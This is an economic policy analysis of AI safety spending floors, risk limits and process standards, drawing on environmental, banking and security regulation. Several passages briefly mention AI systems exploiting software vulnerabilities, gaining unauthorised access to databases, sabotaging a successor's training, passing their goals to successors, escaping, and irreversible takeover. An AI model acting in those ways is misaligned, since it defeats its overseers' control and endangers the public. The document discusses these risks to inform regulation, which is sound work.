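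Comparing changes over time removes lasting differences between plants, but the states that passed planning laws may have been increasing other pressure on polluters in the same years. Other studies of efforts to improve firms' environmental management were less encouraging. For example, about 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme that began in 1998, but many of the improvements they reported were made before then. Many experts who discussed these studies at a second Harvard meeting thought the largest environmental gains need heavy investment or a change of business strategy, and doubted that planning rules alone would bring them about.

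Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, examined a different group of state programmes, which mostly offered factories advice, training, grants or awards. They found that the programmes reduced yearly toxic releases by 11% to 15% across nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003. Some states also charged filing fees and penalised plants that failed to report. In response, plants changed only their releases of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

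If AI developers behave in a similar way, planning rules will do the most to reduce dangers that outsiders can check. The factory evidence is also limited as a guide to AI, because both studies could add up the pounds of chemicals that plants released each year, but no method can count the AI catastrophes that a plan prevented.

### The framework applied to frontier AI

Frontier AI seems to meet the conditions under which process standards work best. Its worst harms have not happened, so nobody can measure them, and developers' methods change from year to year.

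Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its firms are alike and its technology is stable. The few frontier AI developers are arguably quite alike, since they train similar kinds of model on similar chips, and this might make a common technical standard possible. But their technology is not stable, and a required safety technique could be obsolete before the next legislative session.

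Not all AI harm is rare. Scott Singer and colleagues point out in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A regulator could count such incidents and penalise a developer that had too many, or require a model to refuse nearly all dangerous requests in a test. Performance standards could therefore cover frequent and repairable harms, but preventing irreversible ones would have to depend on predictions and good management.

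The Department of Agriculture uses a mixture of this kind, adding limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to the planning rule for meat plants. It doesn't rely on those limits alone, because laboratories can test only a small number of samples and plants must sometimes ship meat before the results arrive. Tests of an AI model have the same weakness, since they cover a tiny fraction of the situations that will arise in use.

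Process standards also need inspectors who can tell a good plan from a bad one. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that meat inspectors typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate plants' plans for controlling contamination. An AI inspector would have a harder job because nobody fully understands how the most capable models work.

A spending floor might be a useful addition to a planning law. Such a law works by itself when firms find it profitable to carry out their plans, as many did in Massachusetts. Coglianese and Lazer think firms more often lack sufficient reason both to plan and to follow through. A developer may write an excellent plan and then leave its safety team without the chips to run the necessary experiments. A floor could guarantee some resources for the work, while the planning rule directed them towards the dangers that matter.

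### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project lists four possible rules for slowing AI development, from the simplest to the most ambitious. It calls them tentative and says its staff worked them out in less than a week. The rules cover most of the range in Coglianese and Lazer's framework, although none is mainly a process standard.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring developers to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Developers could still produce training data for later and find cheaper ways to run existing models, so some progress would continue. The project sees a pause as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

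Minimum compute shares would let training resume slowly. In the main example, a developer must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The project assumes that the safety research would itself advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. Auditors would check how developers used their chips, and developers would have to publish their safety work. The government would measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the shares.

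The project suggests introducing the safety share gradually, starting at around 5%. At that level, little would be lost even if companies in effect spent the whole share on capabilities. The government could raise the share to 25% once the rule was producing safety research without too much capability progress.

Instead of regulating compute shares, the government could cap the abilities of the models that companies use for AI research. The project's best guess is a rule that only models at least nine months old may do or assist with such research. A company's newest model could not then sabotage its successor's training, and the public would probably see new models before companies used them in their own laboratories. The rule would slow development most if AI was rapidly speeding up its own improvement. People who doubt this will happen might accept the rule more easily because they would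 expect it to have little effect. Auditors would have to decide which activities counted as AI research.

The most ambitious option is to set a maximum level of predicted risk, which is a type of performance standard. Several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the danger that a company's work would create over a coming period. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

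The 1% figure comes from an illustration in which AI takes 18 months to progress from fully automating coding to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. The project supposes that going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that risk limits could reduce this to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. If three companies each create a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks are independent, the total is

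1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%.

The project itself calls this limit enormously high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total, which rises with development time. If the same three companies stayed at 1% but took 36 months instead of 18, the total would rise to 66%. A drafter would need to limit the total as well, or lower the monthly limit when development took longer.

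### Why the project prefers a risk limit

The AI Futures Project ranks a well-run risk limit above minimum compute shares because the pace of development is only a rough proxy for danger. Most of the extra time from a fixed share comes while models are still fairly weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research.

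A risk limit would also reward precautions other than delay. Suppose a developer catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. Under a compute rule, the developer could keep using the model as long as the developer met the required percentages. Under a risk limit, it would have a strong reason to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem. It might also choose a safer but much less efficient design, monitor its models more closely or give a named manager the power to shut them down.

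These advantages depend on someone being able to estimate the risk. The evaluation group METR already assesses frontier developers with their consent, but the project concedes that its risk report gives no numerical estimates of the kind the rule would need. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. A government could use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. The project considers compute shares more resistant to these abuses, because they apply equally to all frontier developers and cheating on them is easier to spot. It also warns that a badly run risk limit could displace rules that are harder to manipulate.

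The workshop that Coglianese and Nash described in 2003 anticipated much of this. A limit on existential risk is an extreme case of a standard that nobody can check against events, so firms can easily delude themselves about whether they meet it. One participant warned that close monitoring could leave the government "essentially running everything again". Giving assessors an employee's access to every frontier developer would go a long way toward that.

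The project identifies another weakness of risk limits. A company under a monthly limit has reason to keep its present models safe, but it may neglect research that would produce benefits only years later. A spending floor could support that research, so it isn't redundant even if a risk limit is the better tool for controlling immediate danger.

For now, the ranking describes which kind of regulation would be best if regulators could carry it out well. A government that had to act next month could count AI chips more reliably than it could estimate the chance of human extinction.

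### What governments have chosen

Governments have so far relied mainly on process standards, and some have added loose resource requirements. The table compares five measures that apply, or will soon apply, to frontier developers.

| Measure | Main requirements | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Process, with disclosure |
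| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Process, with disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Process, with outside checks |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 | Assess and reduce the gravest risks, give the responsible staff appropriate resources | Process, with an input standard that sets no amount |
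| White House commitments of 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by 31 December | Process, with an input standard that sets no amount |

California's SB 53 is close to what regulators would choose under Coglianese and Lazer's framework. Singer and colleagues explain that a law passed too early may lock in bad policies, while one passed too late may leave society exposed. California responds to this dilemma by letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it, and giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed its example.

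Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as a goal in its own right when it is meant to inform the public, and as a simple process standard when it is meant to make managers pay attention to harm. SB 53's disclosures serve both purposes to some degree. SB 53 also goes further than the Massachusetts chemicals law by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This stops a developer from ignoring its own framework, but gives it a reason to promise little. Illinois requires audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers. These audits can show whether a company kept its promises, but they can't by themselves make those promises demanding.

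The European code comes closest to a safety spending floor. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree that their management bodies will oversee the resources given to the people responsible for managing the gravest risks, which the code calls systemic. The resources must be appropriate to those risks and include staff, money, information and compute. Signatories also agree not to go ahead with a model that fails their criteria for acceptable risk, so the code includes a performance standard that each company sets for itself.

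Unlike a fixed percentage, "appropriate" lets the amount grow with the danger, but it is hard to enforce. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same difficulty with the Massachusetts regulations, which required "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of reducing toxic chemicals. Inspectors can't easily apply such a vague rule without being arbitrary, and companies may exploit the ambiguity. But a very detailed rule takes away the freedom that makes process standards worthwhile for firms. A drafter could keep the European wording and add a numerical minimum, so that a developer would have to spend at least the set share, and more if its own risk assessment called for it.

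The White House commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to them, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by the end of January 2027. A safety team is an input, but a promise to have one doesn't specify how many people or chips it will get. The new standards could set those numbers without an act of Congress, though the companies would have to agree to them.

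## Predict how the regulated firm will respond

A developer that has to do more safety work may cut capability research to pay for it, or expand capability research because safer models are easier to sell. The effect of a safety spending floor on harm depends on how the developer responds. Environmental economists have studied a similar problem in firms that must use more of an input that reduces pollution.

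### A firm with one polluting and one cleaning input

Helfand (1988), in *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control*, models a firm that makes one product from two inputs. Both inputs raise output, but one increases pollution and the other reduces it. The firm takes prices as given and chooses the amount of each input to maximize profit. Each extra unit of an input adds less output than the last. Pollution rises more than proportionally with the polluting input, while each extra unit of the cleaning input removes less pollution than the last.

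The model covers five kinds of standard, the last in two versions. This line of work appeared in Helfand's *Standards versus Standards* (*American Economic Review*, 1991). The table shows how the firm normally responds when each standard becomes stricter.

| Standard | Polluting input | Cleaning input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on total pollution | Falls | Rises | Rises or falls |
| Limit on pollution per unit of output | Falls | Rises | Rises or falls |
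| Limit on pollution per unit of an input | Falls | Rises | Rises or falls |
| Limit on output | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Limit on the polluting input | Falls | Rises or falls | Falls |
| Required minimum of the cleaning input | Rises or falls | Rises | Rises |

A required minimum of the cleaning input is the standard most like a safety spending floor. It is also the only standard under which it is unclear whether the firm will normally use less of the polluting input.

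An invented farm shows why. It uses x tonnes of fertiliser and employs y people to look after the soil. The workers plant strips of grass that catch polluted run-off, but they also spread the fertiliser more evenly, so each tonne does more for the harvest. In thousands of dollars,

profit = 10x − ½x² + xy − 7y − 2y²,

and

pollution = 0.1x² ÷ (1 + y).

The term xy means that each worker raises the value of a tonne of fertiliser to the farm by $1,000. Without regulation, the farm uses 11 tonnes and employs one worker. If the law sets the number of workers, the farm buys fertiliser until another tonne would add nothing to its profit, which happens when 10 − x + y = 0, or x = 10 + y. The farm therefore buys one more tonne for every worker the law makes it hire.

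The next table compares three ways of bringing the farm's pollution down to 4. Fractions of a worker stand for part-time work.

| Rule | Fertiliser | Workers | Pollution | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 51.5 |
| Limit on pollution | 10.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| Limit on fertiliser | 6.3 | 0 | 4.0 | 43.2 |
| Minimum number of workers | 13.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 40.8 |

A direct limit on pollution costs the farm 1.5 in profit, because the farm can choose the cheapest mix of slightly less fertiliser and slightly more labour. Requiring a minimum number of workers costs it 10.7, about seven times as much, because it has to hire enough workers to clean up after the extra fertiliser as well as the original amount. Under the fertiliser limit, the farm lets its only worker go because too little fertiliser is left to make the job worthwhile.

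Helfand ranks the standards by input use and output for any firm that fits these assumptions, provided that they all achieve the same pollution level. A limit on output leads to the lowest input use and output, followed by a limit on the polluting input, a limit on pollution itself, limits on pollution per unit of another quantity, and a required minimum of the cleaning input. The direct limit on pollution always leaves the firm with the most profit.

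A required minimum of the cleaning input may also fail to reduce pollution at all. In Helfand's notation, each extra unit of the cleaning input changes pollution by

A₂ − A₁ × (f₁₂ ÷ f₁₁).

A₂ is the direct cleaning effect, which is negative, and A₁ is the pollution from one more unit of the polluting input. The term −f₁₂/f₁₁ is how much more of the polluting input the firm uses in response. In this term, f₁₂ measures how much one input raises the usefulness of the other, and f₁₁, which is always negative, measures how quickly the polluting input becomes less useful as the firm adds more.

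For the unregulated farm, A₂ is about −3.0, A₁ is 1.1 and the farm buys one more tonne of fertiliser per worker, so pollution changes by −3.0 + 1.1 = −1.9 per worker at first. If the farm bought four tonnes per worker instead of one, the change would be −3.0 + 4.4 = +1.4, and a rule requiring more cleaning would make the river dirtier. If the workers instead reduced the need for fertiliser, f₁₂ would be negative and the rule would cut pollution by more than its drafters expected.

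Other standards can backfire too. Fullerton and Heutel (2007) note in *The General Equilibrium Incidence of Environmental Mandates* that, in Helfand's analysis, a limit on pollution per unit of output may increase total pollution. A firm can meet such a limit partly by producing more. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency had a similar worry about limits on pollution per unit of water, because factories could use more water to dilute their waste.

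### Mandated spending in the steel industry

Helfand's model ranks the standards by profit but doesn't show how large the differences are in a real industry. Thomas (1980) estimated them for steel in *Welfare cost of pollution control*. The welfare cost of a rule is what society gives up to comply with it, mainly through costlier production and lower output.

According to Helfand's account of the results, a rule that required steelmakers to spend money on pollution control had a welfare cost 30% to 40% higher than a plain limit on emissions, as did a rule that tied permitted pollution to the amount of a polluting input. But the totals were small, at about 1% of the value of the steel for the emissions limit and up to about 1.4% for the other two rules. Restricting the fuel itself cost about 30% of that value.

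Mandated spending was therefore a tolerable second choice for steel, but it may be a worse one for AI, where the effect of spending is much harder to predict.

A cap on the compute used for capability research resembles the fuel restriction, but the resemblance is a weaker argument against the cap for someone who wants stronger AI models to arrive more slowly. Thomas's calculation treats lost steel as a loss, whereas that person would count some of the lost AI output as a benefit. Helfand points out that limits on output or on the polluting input work best when lower output is itself a goal, as it can be in farming when there are surpluses.

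Helfand also uses the model to predict who will lobby for each standard. People who supply an input prefer rules that increase its use. In the United States, a requirement to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke of coal-fired power plants, protected mining jobs in the eastern states, because power plants could otherwise have met a pollution limit by switching to low-sulphur coal from the West. A safety spending floor would create demand for safety researchers, testing firms and, if spending on compute counted towards the floor, chips. These suppliers would benefit from the spending itself, so their support would not be evidence that the floor reduces harm.

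### Capability effort and safety effort

An AI developer can replace the farm in the example. Let s be its safety effort and c its capability effort, with

c = 10 + ks and harm = 0.1c² ÷ (1 + s).

The number k measures how much capability work changes with each unit of safety work. If k is 0, the developer does the same amount of capability work however much safety work it does. If k is 4, each unit of safety work leads to four more units of capability work, perhaps because more reliable models attract customers and investors. If k is −1, safety work takes people and chips away from capability work one for one. The farm's response of one tonne per worker corresponds to k = 1.

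The numbers are illustrative. The table shows what happens if a rule makes the developer raise its safety effort from 1 to 3.

| k | Capability effort before and after | Harm before and after |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 → 7 | 4.1 → 1.2 |
| 0 | 10 → 10 | 5.0 → 2.5 |
| 2 | 12 → 16 | 7.2 → 6.4 |
| 4 | 14 → 22 | 9.8 → 12.1 |

Tripling the safety effort halves harm when k is 0, leaves it unchanged when k is about 2.6, and increases it by almost a quarter when k is 4. The developer's reported safety share rises from 9% to 23% when k is 0 and from 7% to 12% when k is 4, so a regulator can't tell from an increase in the share whether harm has gone up or down.

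The result also depends on how quickly harm grows with capability. If harm rose in proportion to c instead of c², the developer with k = 4 would become safer, because c ÷ (1 + s) would fall from 7 to 5.5.

Harm also depends on the size of the requirement. When k is positive, harm falls until s reaches 10 ÷ k − 2 and then rises. With k = 2, harm is lowest at s = 3, so requiring 6 units of safety would leave more harm than requiring 3 (6.9 instead of 6.4). A successful trial of a small requirement would therefore not prove that a larger one was safe.

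The analysis so far assumes a required amount of safety work, like Helfand's minimum of the cleaning input. A required share also restrains capability. Under a 25% floor, capability effort may be at most three times safety effort. The developer with k = 4 would like c to be 10 + 4s, which is always more than 3s, so it can't comply just by adding safety work. At s = 3 it would have to hold c to 9, and harm would be 2.0 instead of 12.1.

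A spending floor of this kind acts like a tax on capability work, since the developer must spend another $1 on safety for every extra $3 it spends on capabilities. But as before, the restraint weakens if the developer keeps growing and disappears if it can label capability work as safety.

### Telling which case holds

A regulator could estimate k from the developer's total effort, which rises by 1 + k for every unit of safety work the rule adds. In the example, the total rises from 11 to 13 when k is 0 and from 15 to 25 when k is 4. But real developers' budgets are growing quickly for other reasons, so the regulator would need to know how much the total would have grown without the rule.

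The best way to find out how developers respond to a spending floor would be to apply it to some before others and compare their capability spending. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so one successful product could distort the comparison. A regulator could also raise the floor in steps and check after each one whether capability spending had sped up. The AI Futures Project's plan to begin at around 5% would allow this.

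The regulator could also examine the safety projects themselves. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably probably helps to sell them, while a study of how to shut down an escaped model probably doesn't. If most of the qualifying work is of the first kind, the regulator should expect a high k. It could also check whether product teams use the results, and read the reports on capability effects that *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes that researchers write.

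The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research. If developers don't respond in any other way, this implies a k of 0.2, and raising s from 1 to 3 would cut harm from 5.2 to 2.8. The assumption covers only the direct effect of the research, not the extra money for capability work that safer models might bring in. In Gan's compute model, committing to a fixed safety share has little downside unless safety work advances capability.

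### Developers in a race

Competition affects where a developer finds the resources for extra safety work. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If a firm's resources are fixed, requiring more safety work must slow it down, which is the favourable case of k = −1.

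They find that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. They also find that above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. Firms in this position might support a compulsory floor on safety spending that they would never adopt alone.

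Gan's model of three racing developers also lets them take compute from customers, and its results are less encouraging. When a rule raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, they increase capability research from 50% to 75% and leave no compute for customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls, but the faster race offsets part of the benefit.

The developers speed up because of how they value delay. A month's delay lets safety knowledge accumulate, which removes some of the hazard ahead. A developer accepts the delay only if this reduction makes up for what it loses by arriving later. Acting together, the three would require a reduction of only 0.25% a month, the rate at which they discount later profits. A developer acting alone counts just a third of the hazard its own speed creates, which raises the required reduction to 0.75%. It also wants to beat its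 rivals to a commercial prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%.

When a rule increases safety research, there is less hazard left for delay to remove. A month of waiting then saves less than 8.3%, so the developers speed up until it saves 8.3% again or they run out of compute. The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive. If each month of research yielded 25% more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 63% at the developers' old pace, but only to 66% once they sped up.

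The developers in Gan's model care about reaching the finish and surviving, and they get nothing from serving customers. A real company needs revenue to pay for its chips, so it would be slower to abandon its customers. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that developers choose to spend half their compute on capability research, so the model can't show how strong competition really is. But it does show a response that a drafter could block by requiring a minimum share of compute for customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

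A spending floor may also bind some developers but not their rivals, for instance because the rivals are abroad. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a firm's credible commitment to safety to make its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model with N developers, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the commercial prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each developer would have without winning it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. With three developers the threshold is 3, and Gan happens to use that value, so the rivals don't react at first.

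A government might try to soften the cost of a floor by giving developers cheaper chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* examines what cheaper compute would do to safety. Each developer in the model buys as much compute as it wants and divides it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster costs everyone. Compute devoted to safety raises the odds of avoiding a disaster with exponent α, compute devoted to performance raises performance with exponent β, and performance lowers the odds with exponent θ. If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by m, it multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by

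m^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1, or 90%. If θ is 2, doubling all compute lowers the odds to 6.4 to 1, or 86%, even though the developer's safety share stays the same. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds to 10.7 to 1. For identical developers, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α ÷ β.

Subsidizing only the more careful developer doesn't reliably solve the problem. A moderate subsidy can lead its rival to reduce safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not make up for the loss. A subsidy large enough that the rival can no longer compete does work, because the leader can then concentrate on safety. These results come from computer solutions for many combinations of parameter values, not from a general proof, and they assume that the reward for winning doesn't grow with performance.

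In these models, developers choose their allocation once, but in practice they watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds the complication that others can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. A regulator who looked only at released products would be late to notice that a developer had responded to a spending floor by speeding up.

### How banks raised their capital ratios

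Researchers have observed how banks respond to a legal minimum ratio, but nobody has yet observed how an AI developer responds to one. If the example bank's supervisor demanded a capital ratio of 12%, the bank could raise its equity from 6 to 7.2 or cut its risk-weighted assets from 60 to 50. It could make that cut, for example, by not replacing company loans worth 10 when borrowers repay them, and repaying some of its own debts.

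The effect of a capital requirement on lending is usually hard to measure, because the requirement applies to every bank at once and the economy changes at the same time. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) studies an exception. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told some banks to reach a capital ratio of 9% by the end of June 2012, under a narrow definition of capital called core tier 1. In each country it selected banks from the largest down until they covered half of the banking sector. A bank that had to comply in one country could therefore be the same size as an exempt bank in another, and the study compared such banks.

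According to the summary in Mosk's *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (2018), the selected banks raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the comparison banks did. Capital grew by 19% in both groups, so the difference came from risk-weighted assets, which the selected banks reduced, mainly by lending less to companies and retail customers.

To check that borrowers hadn't simply wanted fewer loans, the study looked at companies that borrowed from several banks. The selected banks cut their supply of these shared loans by 17 percentage points relative to the others. Companies that had relied heavily on the selected banks then grew more slowly, by 4 percentage points for assets, 6 for investment and 5 for sales. The slowdown was concentrated in unlisted companies, which have fewer other ways to raise money.

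Debt overhang is one likely reason the banks didn't issue shares. When a bank has a lot of debt, new equity makes that debt safer, so part of the benefit goes to creditors and shareholders resist paying for it. Banks with more subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debts, were indeed more likely to shrink. Banks also made their capital look somewhat higher by using their discretion over what counts as capital, according to *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020).

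Debt overhang is a poor reason to expect AI developers to shrink, because safety spending doesn't protect creditors the way bank capital does. But a developer facing a short deadline would have another reason to shrink, because it can reassign chips or delay a training run much faster than it can hire good safety researchers.

A bank can meet a higher capital ratio by lending less, so Mosk recommends that regulators who want to avoid this set the amount of new capital a bank must raise, as American regulators did in their 2009 stress test. A required safety share would likewise give an AI developer a reason to cut capability research, though some AI regulators would welcome that.

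The denominator of the safety share determines which activities a developer has reason to cut. If it is the total budget, the developer can raise the share by serving fewer customers, without cutting capability research. If it is the research budget, serving fewer customers alone doesn't raise the share.

### Capital rules and the willingness to gamble

Capital requirements can also change how much risk a bank takes with the assets it keeps. The economists Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz argued in 2000 that they can raise or lower this risk. More equity gives the owners more to lose, which discourages gambling. But if equity is expensive for the bank, the requirement reduces its future profits, which gives the owners less reason to protect the bank's future.

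Take a bet that gains 5 or loses 7 with equal probability, offered to a bank with equity of 2. If the bet fails, so does the bank, and the owners lose their equity and all future profits, which are worth 4 to them today. The bet is worth

½ × 5 − ½ × (2 + 4) = −0.5,

so they refuse it. Now a new rule raises equity to 3 but cuts the value of future profits to 1. The bet becomes worth

½ × 5 − ½ × (3 + 1) = +0.5,

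and they accept. If future profits had kept their value of 4, the higher equity would have made the owners more cautious, since the bet would have been worth −1.

This effect could occur even if Admati and Hellwig are right that equity costs society less than it costs banks, because owners respond to their own profits. The two opposing effects might also help explain why Jordà and colleagues found no clear link between capital and the number of banking crises.

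A safety spending floor could reduce a developer's future profits in the same way, but without putting any more of its owners' money at risk. Suppose a developer expects future profits worth 6, and can release a risky model that is equally likely to gain it 5 or destroy the company. It refuses, because the release is worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 6 = −0.5. If a floor reduces its future profits to 4, the release is worth +0.5, so the developer goes ahead. The floor might not have this effect if the research it funds makes the release less dangerous, or if customers pay more for a safer product. The danger is greatest when the floor is expensive and the research achieves little.

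## Set the required level

A safety spending floor wastes money and may push a developer into riskier releases if it is too high, and it changes nothing if it is too low. Bank regulators can consult long records of defaults and crises when they choose a percentage, but no such records exist for AI, and most proposed percentages rest on analogy or judgment.

### Calibrating capital from loan losses

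Large banks that estimate credit risk with their own models put the results into a formula that the Basel Committee published in 2004. The committee designed it so that capital would cover a year's unexpected loan losses in all but one year in a thousand, a standard of 99.9% confidence. For each unit lent,

capital = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD].

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan the bank loses in a default. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy, and therefore each other. N is the normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability, and G is its inverse. The term beginning with N is the default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year.

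Suppose a bank lends 100 to companies that each have a 1% chance of default, and it loses 45% of any loan that defaults. The committee sets R at about 19% for such companies. In an average year the bank loses 0.45, which its interest income should cover. In the one-in-a-thousand year, 14% of the companies default and the bank loses 6.3. It needs capital to cover the difference, about 5.9, plus an addition for loans that last longer than a year. If the chance of default were 2%, it would need about 7.7 instead of 5.9.

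No bank has a thousand years of loan records, and the rules let banks estimate default rates from as little as five, so the estimated severity of the worst year in a thousand depends on R and on the assumed shape of the normal curve. In a note explaining the formula, the committee said it chose such a high confidence level partly because of possible estimation errors.

The overall level of required capital also comes partly from precedent. The committee had settled on 8% in 1988, and when it introduced the formula, it added a scaling factor to keep total capital in the banking system about the same. Loan data therefore influenced how the requirement differs between loans more than it influenced the general level.

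### Weighing capital against the cost of crises

Economists have tried to find the best general level of bank capital by comparing costs and benefits. More capital should make banking crises rarer, but banks may charge more for loans, which reduces investment and output. The best ratio is the one at which the cost of another percentage point equals its benefit.

*The Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital*, a review of this research, reports the Basel Committee's 2010 estimates that the yearly probability of a crisis is 4.6% at a capital ratio of 7% and 0.3% at 15%. If each added percentage point of capital cuts that probability by the same proportion, the cut is about 29% per point. Suppose each point also costs 0.1% of GDP a year. The best ratio then depends on how much damage a crisis does.

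| Cost of a crisis, as a share of one year's GDP | Best capital ratio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% |
| 60% | 13.6% |
| 160% | 16.4% |

The committee's own estimates of the damage covered about this range, depending on how much of the lost output never came back.

Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish (2017), in *An Empirical Economic Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital*, put the best capital ratio for the United States between just over 13% and 26%. They allowed for other rules that already make crises less likely, such as those on liquidity and on winding up failed banks. The range is wide because they had a lot of latitude in choosing their assumptions. They single out the assumption about how much output is lost in a crisis, in a passage quoted by CSFME, a financial research centre.

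The cost of capital is uncertain too. The Financial Services Forum's *Fixing What Ain't Broken* lists estimates of how much one more percentage point of capital raises loan rates, including 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09 percentage points. The Forum represents large American banks, which have an interest in lower requirements. It equates the 0.07 estimate, from Firestone and colleagues, with a loss of $33 billion in GDP a year, or roughly 0.1%. Barth and Miller find that benefits equal costs when capital is 19% of total assets, which is much stricter than 19% of risk-weighted assets.

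These calculations may also assume the wrong kind of benefit. Jordà and colleagues found no clear evidence that more capital makes crises rarer, but they did find that economies recover better from crises when banks hold more of it. So even with well over a century of banking crises to study, economists disagree by a factor of two about the best capital ratio and are unsure why capital helps.

### The last dollar of safety spending

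The same reasoning gives a condition for AI safety spending. Suppose a developer spends s billion dollars on safety, and an accident that would do damage D has probability

p₀ × e^(−as).

Here p₀ is the probability without any safety spending, and a measures how effective the spending is. As in the earlier formula for expected harm, each extra billion spent removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, about 10% if a is 0.1.

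Society wants to minimize the spending plus the expected harm, s + p₀De^(−as). It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

a × p₀ × D × e^(−as) = 1, which gives s = ln(a × p₀ × D) ÷ a.

If a × p₀ × D is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents at most a dollar of harm, so the best amount is zero.

Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening and would cause $1,000 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. The last column shows what happens if the damage is ten times as large.

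| Effectiveness a, per $1 billion | Best spending | Remaining probability | Best spending if damage is $10,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1% | $23.0 billion |
| 0.5 | $3.2 billion | 0.2% | $7.8 billion |
| 1 | $2.3 billion | 0.1% | $4.6 billion |

More effective safety spending doesn't always justify a larger amount. Raising effectiveness from 0.5 to 1 lowers the best amount because the developer finishes the safety work sooner. Weak safety work can justify either no spending or the most spending, depending on how much is at stake.

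Nobody has measured *a* for AI. An estimate would require knowing how many accidents developers would have had with less safety spending, and the accidents that matter most haven't happened.

The formula also gives an amount of money rather than a share of the research budget. The hypothetical developer from earlier has a research budget of $6 billion, so $3.2 billion would be 54% of it. For a developer with the same accident risk and a research budget of $60 billion, the same amount would be 5%. A fixed share is right for both only if the best amount grows in proportion to the budget.

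The example does show why a developer may need a legal requirement. If the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $1 billion, and its cheapest choice at all three values of a is to spend nothing on safety.

### A ceiling from computer security

Since a is unknown, a limit that held for every value of a would be useful. Gordon and Loeb (2002) found one for computer security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, a firm faces a possible loss from a security breach and can spend money to make the breach less likely, with diminishing returns. For two broad families of functions linking spending to risk, the firm should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of the loss it expects without protection.

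The exponential function above belongs to one of those families. If L is the expected harm without any safety spending, here $10 billion, the best spending divided by L is

ln(aL) ÷ (aL).

This fraction has a maximum of 1/e, reached when aL equals e (about 2.72), so the best amount in the example is at most $3.7 billion for any value of a.

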